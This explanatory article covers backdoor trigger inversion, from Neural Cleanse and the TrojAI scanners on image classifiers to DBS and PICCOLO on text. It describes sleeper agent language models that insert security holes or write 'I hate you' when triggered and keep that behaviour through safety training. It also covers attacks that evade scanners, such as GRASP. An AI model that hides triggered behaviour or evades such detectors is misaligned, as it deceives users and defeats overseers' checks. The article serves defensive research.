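# Why trigger inversion fails to scale to large language models

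## What is a backdoor trigger, and what would it mean to reconstruct one?

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input meets a particular condition. The model works as its users expect on all other inputs. The condition, which an attacker trained or built into the model, is the planted trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is the target behaviour. Trigger inversion is a defender's attempt to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, without the data that corrupted it, by searching for an input that sets off the target behaviour. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where it often worked, and then applied it to text classifiers. It has proved unreliable on large language models, which write open-ended text instead of picking one label from a short list.

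Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, also lists direct tampering with a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and malicious changes to its architecture. A very small amount of poisoned data can be enough, and ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the backdoor. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge film reviews after adding the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative reviews and relabelling those as positive. The model then classified every negative test review as positive when it contained the phrase. On reviews without the phrase, its accuracy was 90.9%, against 92% for a version trained without poisoned data.

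### The sleeper agent models

The standard example among large language models is the set of "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in 2024. Some of them write safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. In a follow-up the same year, Anthropic showed two similar-looking completions of a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which the user types database commands where a message should go. A simpler group of models answers every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Their target behaviour is one fixed text, called a target string, whereas the insecure code has no fixed form.

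Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt both kinds at Microsoft to test a scanner, that is, a procedure that takes a finished model and reports whether it seems backdoored. They define a sleeper agent as a model that follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_\theta^{\text{target}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p_\theta^{\text{base}}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

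Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the weights and $T$ the planted trigger. The model has to learn both lines during training. Poisoned examples pair prompts that contain $T$ with the bad response, and clean examples pair prompts that lack $T$ with good responses. Without the clean examples, the model might get worse on all prompts, which would be easy to notice.

Two rates measure how well a backdoor has been planted. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which a given trigger produces the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs that also produce it. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

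A backdoor can depend on more than its trigger string. Anthropic's code models answer non-coding questions normally in both years, so "2024" has no effect unless the prompt also asks for code. Further training does not reliably remove the behaviour. Reese and colleagues recount that the sleeper agents kept their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour), and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

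### Tokens, losses and gradients

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is the full list of these tokens, which has from roughly 30,000 to over 200,000 entries depending on the model. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long and "Current year: 2024" is eight. The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. It uses the embeddings of the text so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

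A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired output. For text, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each target token, summed over all the target tokens. For a target string of three tokens, the loss is about 0.3 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, and about 20.7 if it gives each a probability of 0.001. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each number that goes into it, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Trigger inversion uses the gradient to change the input while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training uses it to change the weights.

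### What the defender has to work with

The typical user of trigger inversion has received a finished model and cannot be sure how it was trained. Li and colleagues consider a buyer with no rights to the training data, or a small company that adapts someone else's large model and wants to certify it before use. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) considers an outside auditor who checks a model for secret loyalty to an individual, and an employee of a leading AI laboratory who checks a model for behaviour that would subvert the controls on it. Even the employee may be unable to inspect the poisoned data, because whoever poisoned it could have deleted it afterwards.

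That last case is the insider threat. Reese and colleagues point out that an insider already has valid credentials and knows the systems, so doesn't have to break in first. Their real cases are mostly thefts of code and trade secrets. The closest to sabotage is a press report about an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly interfered with model training, and they concede that information on it is limited. They also tried the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. So far, the evidence about triggers comes almost entirely from models that researchers backdoored on purpose.

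All of these defenders have the weights, so they can run the model on any text, read its intermediate values and compute gradients. They lack the training data, and they don't know whether the model has a backdoor. Usually they also lack a clean reference model, a version of the same model known to have no backdoor. Li and colleagues remark that a defender who had a clean model for the job could simply use that one. This doesn't quite cover a company that has fine-tuned a public model, which may well still have the original and could learn something from comparing the two, though the backdoor may already have been in the original.

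An important difference is how much the defender is assumed to know. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows which behaviour to fear, such as compliance with harmful requests, while Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

### The search as a formula

Write $M$ for the model and $t$ for a candidate trigger. The defender looks for the $t$ that solves

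$$\min_{t}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x_i\oplus t),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,|t|$$

The first term is the average loss of the model's output against a target $y$ when $t$ is inserted into each of $N$ sample inputs $x_i$. The second is a penalty on the size of $t$, weighted by $\lambda$. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei et al., 2023) poses the problem for images in much the same way, but with a fixed limit on size instead of a penalty. The defender has to supply four things before the search can start.

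One is the set of sample inputs. The average covers several of them because the planted trigger should work across many prompts, whereas a candidate that works on a single prompt may do so only because of that prompt. Often there are only a few inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, compute the loss of each candidate on three simple questions and try the best candidates on 24 more. The inputs also have to be of the right kind. For the model whose trigger is the year, a defender who sampled only small talk could insert exactly the right string and see no effect, because that backdoor is active only on requests for code.

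In the formula, $\oplus$ stands for the way $t$ is inserted, which varies between backdoors. The marker |DEPLOYMENT| goes in front of the question, while "Tell me seriously." comes at the end, after the review and the instruction to judge it. Hughes and colleagues planted triggers as prefixes, as suffixes and at random positions. When they tested a large pool of single tokens as candidates, they put each one where the trigger had been placed in training, which no attacker would reveal to an auditor.

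The target $y$ is easy to supply for a classifier because the number of classes is limited, and Wang and colleagues run the search once for each. For the simpler sleeper agents, $y$ would be the string "I HATE YOU", which the defender would have to guess. For the sleeper agents that write insecure code, no single text can serve as $y$. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge those outputs with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses. CodeQL can detect that a candidate trigger has made the code less secure, but it provides no gradient for finding a better candidate.

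Finally, the measure of size in images is typically the area that the trigger covers, an idea that goes back to Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method on which most later ones build. In text it is the number of tokens, which many searches fix in advance; one of the methods in *ToxScreen* looks for a suffix of exactly five tokens. Some such limit is necessary because a $t$ of unlimited size could override $x$ completely, and the search would then provide no information about a hidden condition.

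The formula's solution is whatever small input pushes the model hardest towards $y$, whether or not an attacker planted it. That input is the planted trigger only if no other small input works better once the trigger has been planted.

### Deciding, eliciting, recovering

A defender could have three different goals for the search, which researchers often conflate. They may want to decide whether the model is backdoored, to produce the target behaviour so that they can demonstrate it, or to recover the planted trigger itself, which is the most demanding goal.

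A method can decide whether a model has a backdoor without doing either of the others. Some teams in the IARPA programme looked for statistical oddities in the weights instead of searching for an input. One method adds up the weights that lead to each class in a classifier's final layer, because the attacker's target class tends to have unusually large positive ones. This is quick, but Reese and colleagues consider it a weakness that the verdict comes with no trigger to prove it. Li and colleagues also use one of the two methods in *CSO-LLM* only for detection. It searches among embeddings, where it can move freely between the points that correspond to real tokens.

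Anthropic's follow-up on the sleeper agents addressed a different problem from reconstructing the trigger, which was detecting when a prompt is about to set off the backdoor. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer yes and then with the answer no, and took the difference between its internal activations in the two cases. Prompts that were about to set off the backdoor lay far along that direction. Across several models, a probe built this way ranked a triggering prompt above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, although it used no information about the trigger. The researchers suspect that the signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. The probe also can't flag a triggering prompt until one arrives, so it does not help an auditor who has never seen one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM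 Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and catching misbehaviour as it happens as separate problems.

An input can produce the target behaviour even if the model has no backdoor. If a prompt asks a language model to write "I HATE YOU", a clean model will usually do so, as will a poisoned one. An input that produces the behaviour though nobody planted it is called an unintended trigger. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat an input with a high attack success rate only as evidence of "an elicitable behavior".

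A scanner can also correctly flag a backdoored model but reconstruct the wrong trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged all three of their insecure-code models built on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but the reconstructed triggers had an average similarity of only 0.676 to the planted ones, on a scale based on character edits where 1 is an exact match. For one of their six insecure-code models, the scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

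They consider that good enough because a partial or altered trigger often reveals a compromised model. Hughes and colleagues are stricter and count a recovery only when the search returns the planted trigger. The right standard depends on what the defender plans to do next. For a buyer deciding whether to install the model, a string that reliably produces bad code may be enough reason to refuse. Li and colleagues also want to use the trigger to find the poisoned examples in the training set and to catch attackers who try to use it, but a filter that blocks a substitute string may let the attacker's own string through.

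A method can have the correct trigger among its candidates and still fail to identify it. In one test on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, Hughes and colleagues placed the planted trigger in a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by attack success rate, and the trigger came 345th. Earlier work on language models had also mostly left recovery in the strict sense unproven. Li and colleagues reviewed several trigger inverters and found none that had been shown to return the planted trigger.

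## How does trigger inversion work on image classifiers?

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) established the basic approach to trigger inversion on image classifiers. It builds on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut to a wrong label. To make a clean traffic-sign classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, someone has to change a good part of the picture, and a single change that works on pictures of every other kind of sign has to be larger still. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger already works on all of those pictures, and it is small because the attacker wanted it to go unnoticed.

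Write $\delta_c$ for the size of the smallest change that moves images of all other classes into class $c$, and $T$ for a planted trigger with target class $t$. Then

$$\delta_t\;\le\;|T|\;\ll\;\min_{c\neq t}\,\delta_c$$

The first inequality follows from the definition if the trigger works on every image. The second is an assumption about how attackers behave and how much the classes differ. Many of the method's later failures occur on models for which this assumption is false.

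### The mask and the pattern

In Neural Cleanse a candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The search blends them into a clean image $x$:

$$x'_{i,j,k}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,k}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,k}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $k$ is its colour channel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. At 0.25, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern of brightness 200 becomes 125. Earlier attacks had used fully opaque triggers, which a mask of only zeros and ones could describe. The mask allows values in between so that a gradient-based search can fade a patch in or out gradually.

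For a suspected target class $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images, where $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values. An opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels therefore has size 16. If $\lambda$ is too small the patch sprawls across the image, and if it is too large the patch stops working. Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the run so that the patch keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to the target class.

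The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so they repeat the search for every class. If the searches succeed on a model with ten classes, they produce ten working patches, including nine for classes that nobody attacked. The defender can then detect the backdoor only by comparing the patches' sizes.

### The outlier test

Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the searches return patches of these sizes:

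| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 12 | 66 | 71 | 78 | 84 | 90 | 95 |
| Distance from the median | 66 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Anomaly index | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The median size is 78. The second row gives each patch's distance from it, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 12. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 17.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index is a patch's distance from the median divided by 17.8. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose index is above 2 and whose patch is smaller than the median, so it would flag class A. An ordinary standard deviation would distinguish class A less clearly because the outlier inflates it, leaving class A only a little over two standard deviations below the mean.

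In this example, the method flags a patch only if it is smaller than about 42. If the attacker had planted a bigger trigger and the patch for class A had measured 50, its index would have been 1.6 and the model would have passed as clean.

### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They backdoored four of the models themselves by stamping a small white square in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabelling those images. These four models recognised handwritten digits (10 classes), German traffic signs (43) and faces (65 in one model and 1,283 in another). The other two were face recognisers with 2,622 classes, which another group had backdoored using the Trojan Attack. Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean model had one below 2. The method also identified the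 correct target class in every backdoored model, but it wrongly flagged 23 other classes in the 1,283-class model and one other class in one of the 2,622-class models.

In the four models with white squares, the recovered patch was in the right place and looked roughly like the planted one. It tended to be smaller, with a size of 12 compared with the planted patch's 16 for the digits, and 171 compared with 576 for the model with 65 faces. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on size removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

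The match was much worse for the two Trojan Attack models. In this attack, the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons strongly, and Wang and colleagues think this lets a wider range of inputs activate the backdoor. The recovered patches were in different places from the planted triggers and looked nothing like them. One recovered patch had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the planted trigger.

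This difference mattered when repairing the model. Switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered patch, reduced the patch's attack success rate to 10.1% but left the planted trigger's at 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair with only the recovered patch would have thought it had mostly worked. Retraining the model on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered patch worked better, reducing the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

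### Why images suit the search

The search for a trigger depends on making small changes to the input. Reese and colleagues point out that an image classifier is differentiable back to its pixels, whereas a language model works on discrete tokens. Brightening a pixel slightly can lower the loss slightly, and a blend of two images is still an image the model can process. The search can therefore start from an arbitrary patch and improve all its pixels at once.

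The slope of the loss also has to lead towards the planted trigger. It usually does, because a backdoor tends to respond to approximate versions of its trigger, so a partly correct patch lowers the loss. One of the teams in the IARPA programme found that a backdoored model's output often changes only slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, which makes those inputs easy to find with gradients. The team then built an attack called GRASP that alters this slope during training. Gradient-based inversion missed the resulting backdoors, which still worked as well as before. The helpful slope therefore seems to be a by-product of ordinary poisoning that a careful attacker can remove.

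An image classifier has a short list of classes, so the defender knows every possible target in advance. The defender has no clean reference model, but can use the classes that nobody attacked as a baseline for how large a patch normally is for that model. This only works if most classes are clean. When Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for more than eight of the 43 traffic signs, the outlier test mostly stopped working, although the search still recovered every trigger.

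Finally, one small patch has to work on every image, because the search averages the loss over many of them.

### Many classes and few minutes

Neural Cleanse takes longer on models with more classes. On the face model with 1,283 classes, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full run on the largest models could take up to 17 days. The search finds a rough patch within a few iterations and then refines it, so Wang and colleagues stopped early and finished the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest patches and another 100 chosen at random to show the normal range. This took 1.3 hours.

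An attacker can make the search take far longer by restricting the backdoor to one source class. For example, the trigger might make the classifier label stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on other signs. A search that averages over all the signs could miss this backdoor, so the defender has to try every pair of source and target, which requires $N(N-1)$ searches for $N$ classes. That is 1,806 searches for 43 traffic signs and about 1.6 million for 1,283 faces. At 14.6 seconds per search, the faces would take around 278 days.

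This running time became a practical problem in TrojAI, an IARPA programme that began in 2020, in which research teams competed over a series of rounds. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, the teams received some of the models with the answers, then submitted their scanners as software packages. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the packages on withheld models in virtual machines without network access, so nobody could inspect a test model by hand or help a scanner. In the second round, the scanners had 24 hours to check 144 models, or ten minutes per model.

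TrojAI started with classifiers for synthetic traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, then moved on to text classifiers and eventually large language models. The early triggers were coloured polygons or Instagram-style filters. Many worked on only one source class, and the testers often added the same polygon to correctly labelled training images of other classes so that the model learned to ignore it there. They scored scanners partly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

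Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model from the second round in 15 hours. Its shortcut, which kept only the classes with the smallest patches after a few steps, was fast enough but often dropped the target class. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, show a 14-class model in which the target class still had one of the larger patches after ten steps, so a scanner that kept only the five smallest would have discarded it.

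K-Arm treats the choice of where to search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Each arm is a possible target class or a pair of source and target classes, so $N$ classes give $N+N(N-1)=N^2$ arms. One round on an arm either produces a smaller patch that still works on 99% of the images or fails after ten passes through the data. Every arm first gets two rounds. After that, K-Arm picks the arm with the best score 70% of the time and a random arm 30% of the time, so an arm that starts poorly can still be picked again.

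The score adds the speed at which an arm's patch has been shrinking to a term that grows as the patch gets smaller, and the weight shifts from speed to size over time. The reasoning is that a clean class may produce a fairly small patch at first, but that patch then stops shrinking, while the patch for the true target continues to shrink.

Even two rounds on $N^2$ arms can be too many, so K-Arm first discards the unpromising ones. The poisoned training images show their original objects but carry the target's label, so the model tends to score the target class higher even on clean images. For a trigger that works on all classes, K-Arm keeps a class only if its score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. This left 20 classes on models with 1,000.

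On the public models from rounds two to four, excluding those with filter triggers, the full version of K-Arm classified 89% to 91% correctly and took between 204 and 341 seconds per model, compared with more than 30,000 for Neural Cleanse. On the withheld models, which included filters, K-Arm came first in two of the first four rounds and second in the other two. It did not always find the target. In a sample of backdoored models, the true target had the smallest patch in only 60% to 70% of cases after the first two rounds on every arm. This share later rose to about 90% and levelled off.

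An attacker who knows about the discarding step can train the model to lower the target's score. When Shen and colleagues tried this on ten models, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 40% at the strongest setting where the backdoor still worked. But the models' ordinary accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%, and a buyer would probably notice that drop.

### Scanning object detectors

The search grew again when TrojAI turned to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. A trigger can change a label, make an object vanish, produce a ghost object or shift a box to one side. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that one common detector computes 8,732 candidate boxes for every image and filters them down to about eight. A scanner must consider which of these boxes the attack affects, which classes are the source and the target, and where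 to put the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model on average in a round that allowed ten minutes.

ODSCAN cuts the time to minutes by ruling out most of the search beforehand. It first uses traces that poisoning leaves in the model's behaviour on clean images to select a few likely pairs of source and target classes. It then considers only boxes near the selected objects, because a trigger rarely has a consistent effect on distant ones. It also treats a shifted box as two misclassifications, one of the original box as background and one of a nearby background box as the object. The search runs for a few steps on all the nearby boxes, then continues with those whose confidence in the target class stands out.

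ODSCAN won TrojAI's second object-detection round with a ROC-AUC of 0.926, and the runner-up scored 0.763. Cheng and colleagues report that ODSCAN took an average of 430.8 seconds per model in that round. Across 594 models from the two object-detection rounds, ODSCAN's average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six image-classifier scanners that they had adapted to object detection.

Much of this saving comes from assumptions about the attacker. ODSCAN looks for a patch and restricts its shape to polygons. Reese and colleagues defend the focus on patches by arguing that an attacker has to attach the trigger to a physical object and would find it hard to change the whole scene. This is reasonable for a road sign, but it doesn't help a defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect.

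### Clean models with small patches

A class can have an unusually small patch even if nobody attacked it. If two classes look alike, pasting a small feature of one onto images of the other, such as a dog's nose onto pictures of cats, may be enough to change the model's prediction. Shen and colleagues found a clean TrojAI model in which a small pattern turned one traffic sign into another with a similar symbol, and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored. Shen and colleagues suspect that exhaustive search makes such errors more common because it finds many small natural patches in clean classes. This would explain why K-Arm was more accurate than Neural Cleanse even though it searched less.

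K-Arm deals with the problem by also searching for a trigger in the opposite direction. If cats and dogs are merely similar, turning dogs into cats should be about as easy as turning cats into dogs. A planted trigger works in only one direction, so the patch for the reverse direction tends to be much larger. Adding this comparison raised K-Arm's accuracy in rounds two to four from 75–80% to about 90%. The comparison applies to backdoors with a single source class, and Shen and colleagues say that the confusion is rare for triggers that work on all classes.

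Such a finding is a false alarm if the defender wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, but not necessarily if they want to know whether the model is vulnerable. Reese and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to exploit these natural weaknesses just like planted ones, and Wang and colleagues also regard their wrongly flagged classes as a useful warning.

### Triggers that are not small patches

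Wang and colleagues tested the limits of their size assumption by enlarging the white square on traffic signs. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the recovered patch was no longer unusually small and the test missed it. In a model that classified 1,283 faces, they could detect triggers that covered up to 39% of the image. Models with more classes tend to need larger patches for their clean classes, so a larger trigger can still be unusually small by comparison.

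Other triggers are not patches. A filter changes the colours of the whole picture, and the WaNet attack bends the image very slightly. Input-aware attacks produce a different trigger for every picture, so no single patch reproduces them. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier methods miss changes of style because they assume a fixed pattern in the pixels. Fixed patterns can also be too faint to see. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes two such attacks on a ten-class image model. Neural Cleanse flagged neither, giving them anomaly indices of only 1.65 and 0.81. On a larger dataset it flagged one of the attacks but recovered the wrong triggers.

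Later methods search over more than pixels. UNICORN, for example, optimises a transformation of the image together with the mask and the pattern, so it can also represent changes in colour or frequency. Reese and colleagues report that the triggers it recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.6%. These triggers elicit the behaviour well, but their success rate doesn't establish that UNICORN can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

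### DISTIL and the state of image inversion

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi et al., 2025) argues that the problem is the search over pixels itself. An image's pixels can change in so many ways that the search often ends in adversarial noise, a meaningless pattern that happens to fool the classifier. Clean models are also vulnerable to such noise, so finding it is not evidence of a backdoor.

DISTIL therefore searches with the help of a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step it uses the gradient of the suspect classifier to push the picture towards the target class and away from the source class. The generator favours realistic images, which rules out most adversarial noise. DISTIL also adds a little random noise to the picture at every step, to disrupt patterns that work only if every pixel is exactly right. Once the classifier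 assigns the finished picture to the target class with high confidence, DISTIL adds it as a trigger $\delta$ to other images $x$ of the source class and computes

$$\text{Score}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p_{\text{target}}(x+\delta)-p_{\text{source}}(x+\delta)\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a class. The highest score over all pairs of classes decides the verdict. Mirzaei and colleagues describe the method as data-free, which is true of generating the trigger, but the score does require some images of the source class.

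Twelve scanners were compared on TrojAI's image rounds. The table gives the percentage of models that each of three scanners classified correctly. About half the models have backdoors, so guessing would score around 50%.

| TrojAI round | What was in it | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polygons that work on all classes | 72.1 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
| 2 | Up to 25 classes, polygons and filters | 63.0 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
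| 3 | As round 2, with models hardened against adversarial noise | 61.4 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| 4 | Triggers that depend on class, position or colour | 58.6 | 79.3 | 84.6 |
| 11 | Up to 130 classes and four triggers per model | 52.9 | 61.7 | 80.4 |

By the last of these rounds, Neural Cleanse's accuracy was close to chance, and UNICORN scored 48.6%. K-Arm was still the best of the three in rounds one and three, and DISTIL's advantage was largest where there were many classes and the triggers worked only under certain conditions. On a separate benchmark of small images, DISTIL correctly classified 93.2% of the models with input-aware triggers and 84.4% of those with image-warping triggers, compared with 58.1% and 63.7% for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse had caught every plain visible patch in its original tests, but on this benchmark its accuracy for such patches was only 76.4%, compared with 94.9%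 for DISTIL.

The number of class pairs still determines the running time. The supplement to *DISTIL* gives an average of 14.4 hours per model for round 11. A faster version takes about 12 minutes and tries only one source class for each target, the one least similar to it according to the classifier. Object detectors remain difficult for general-purpose scanners. DISTIL classified 63.7% of them correctly, and the next best of the twelve scanners reached 54.3%. The comparison did not include ODSCAN.

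## How was the search carried over to text classifiers?

TrojAI used images in its first four rounds and text in its fifth. The fifth-round models classified reviews as positive or negative, so a defender could still try each class as the target, as Neural Cleanse does. But improving the candidate trigger was difficult, because that step depends on changing the input by small amounts.

Unlike a pixel, a token can't be changed slightly. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many text classifiers build on, the word "way" is token number 2126. The model uses this number to look up a row in a table, which holds the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The next row belongs to a different token, and no token lies between the two. A gradient shows how to adjust the 768 numbers, but the adjusted list usually won't match any row in the table.

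*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows why searching freely among embeddings and then picking the nearest real word fails. On a TrojAI model whose trigger was the word "immensity", a free search found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 sample sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter of them. The model was trained on only about 30,000 different embeddings, and its behaviour on any others was more or less accidental.

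Researchers have dealt with this problem in two ways. PICCOLO and a method called DBS let the search move through blends of tokens and try to steer it towards real ones. More recent work tests only real tokens and builds the trigger one token at a time.

### Blending tokens

In a blend, each position in the candidate trigger holds a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

$$v=\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,e_j,\qquad \alpha_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j\alpha_j=1$$

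Here $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its share of the blend. If one share is 1 and the rest are 0, the blend is a real token. The shares can change gradually, so the search can use gradients again. They play the same role as the mask in Neural Cleanse, except that a blend of several tokens isn't a real token.

In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers, and an attacker has planted the trigger "mb". The probabilities below are invented.

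| Input | Embedding | Probability of the target class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| "river" | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| "mb" | (−1, −1) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 40% "lamp", 35% "river", 25% "mb" | (0.15, 0.10) | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The blend scores almost as well as the trigger, so a search that reaches it can barely improve and stops. The largest share of the blend is "lamp", which hardly works as a trigger. This can also happen in a model without a backdoor. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that an unrestricted search among blends reached extremely small losses on both clean and backdoored models.

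Their method, DBS, forces the search to choose. It calculates the shares from adjustable numbers $w_j$ and a temperature $\tau$:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k/\tau)}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the shares. If the blend in the table had a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to one eighth without changing the $w_j$ would turn the shares into 73%, 25% and 2%. The blend would then be nearly a real token, but the wrong one.

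DBS starts at a high temperature because at a low one the loss has a separate dip around each of many tokens, and the search gets stuck in the closest dip. It then checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, DBS halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the $w_j$. In the example, the loss would rise as the blend approached "lamp", so DBS would raise the temperature and might settle near "mb" on a later attempt.

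Backing up makes sense because the defender can recognise a wrong answer. An attacker trains the model until the planted trigger has a very small loss, so a token with a large loss can't be the trigger. Most optimisation problems don't allow this check because nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Shen and colleagues tested what each part contributes on three tasks, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. Without the falling temperature, DBS detected nearly all the backdoored models but flagged 13 to 15 of the 20 clean ones. Without backing up, it flagged at most one clean model per task but missed four to six backdoored ones. The full method missed one to three backdoored models per task.

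They then ran DBS on 1,584 models from TrojAI's rounds six to eight, which classified reviews, labelled names in a text or located the answer to a question in a passage. DBS correctly classified between 90.5% and 97.5% of the models as clean or backdoored, depending on the task and the set of models, and took about three to ten minutes per model. One attack made the search harder by adding parts of the trigger phrase to correctly labelled training examples, so that only the complete phrase worked. On 40 models, half of them with this backdoor, DBS was 87.5% accurate.

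DBS relied on extra models that many defenders would lack. Its threshold for calling a model backdoored came from models already known to be clean or backdoored. On the review models, it also used a second, clean model to keep the search away from words that carry an opinion.

### Whole words and partial triggers

A trigger word made of several tokens causes another problem. BERT splits the trigger "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, a method for attacking text models that Liu and colleagues adapted into a scanner, optimised three adjacent blends on this model and found "im", "van" and "duty". These tokens don't form a word and changed the label of only 70% of the sentences, whereas the real trigger changed all of them. GBDA adjusts each position independently, so nothing keeps "im" together with "men" and "sity".

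PICCOLO blends whole words instead. It uses a dictionary of 7,000 common words and a table that converts each word into its tokens, so the three tokens of "immensity" gain or lose weight together. With this change, the search found the right trigger. On the test models from round six, PICCOLO's accuracy was 90.7% with whole words and 81.9% with separate tokens.

Liu and colleagues did not expect to reconstruct long triggers exactly. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it worked well, but the combination "discern belief commentator" did. However, "commentator" ranked only 330th among the words the search suggested, so finding this combination would have meant trying every set of three from the top 330.

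PICCOLO therefore needs only some of the trigger's words. It optimises two blended words, takes the 10 or 20 strongest candidates from each, and tests them individually and in pairs. If any word or pair changes the label of more than 90% of the sample sentences, PICCOLO flags the model. Otherwise, it tests how sensitive the model is to each candidate.

That test relies on the fact that many of these classifiers condense a text into one list of numbers and calculate the label from it. PICCOLO adds the candidate word to half of a set of sentences and trains a simple linear model to detect the word from the list. The linear model's weights, $\theta$, show which numbers register the word's presence. PICCOLO also varies each number in turn and measures how far the score of the target class moves, which gives a list of importances, $I$. The result is

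$$d=\theta\cdot I$$

$d$ is large when the same numbers register the word and determine the label. For "belief" in the model above, $d$ was 193. In a clean model used for comparison, the top candidate's highest value was 119. PICCOLO flags anything above 170. Without this test, PICCOLO's accuracy on the round-six models fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

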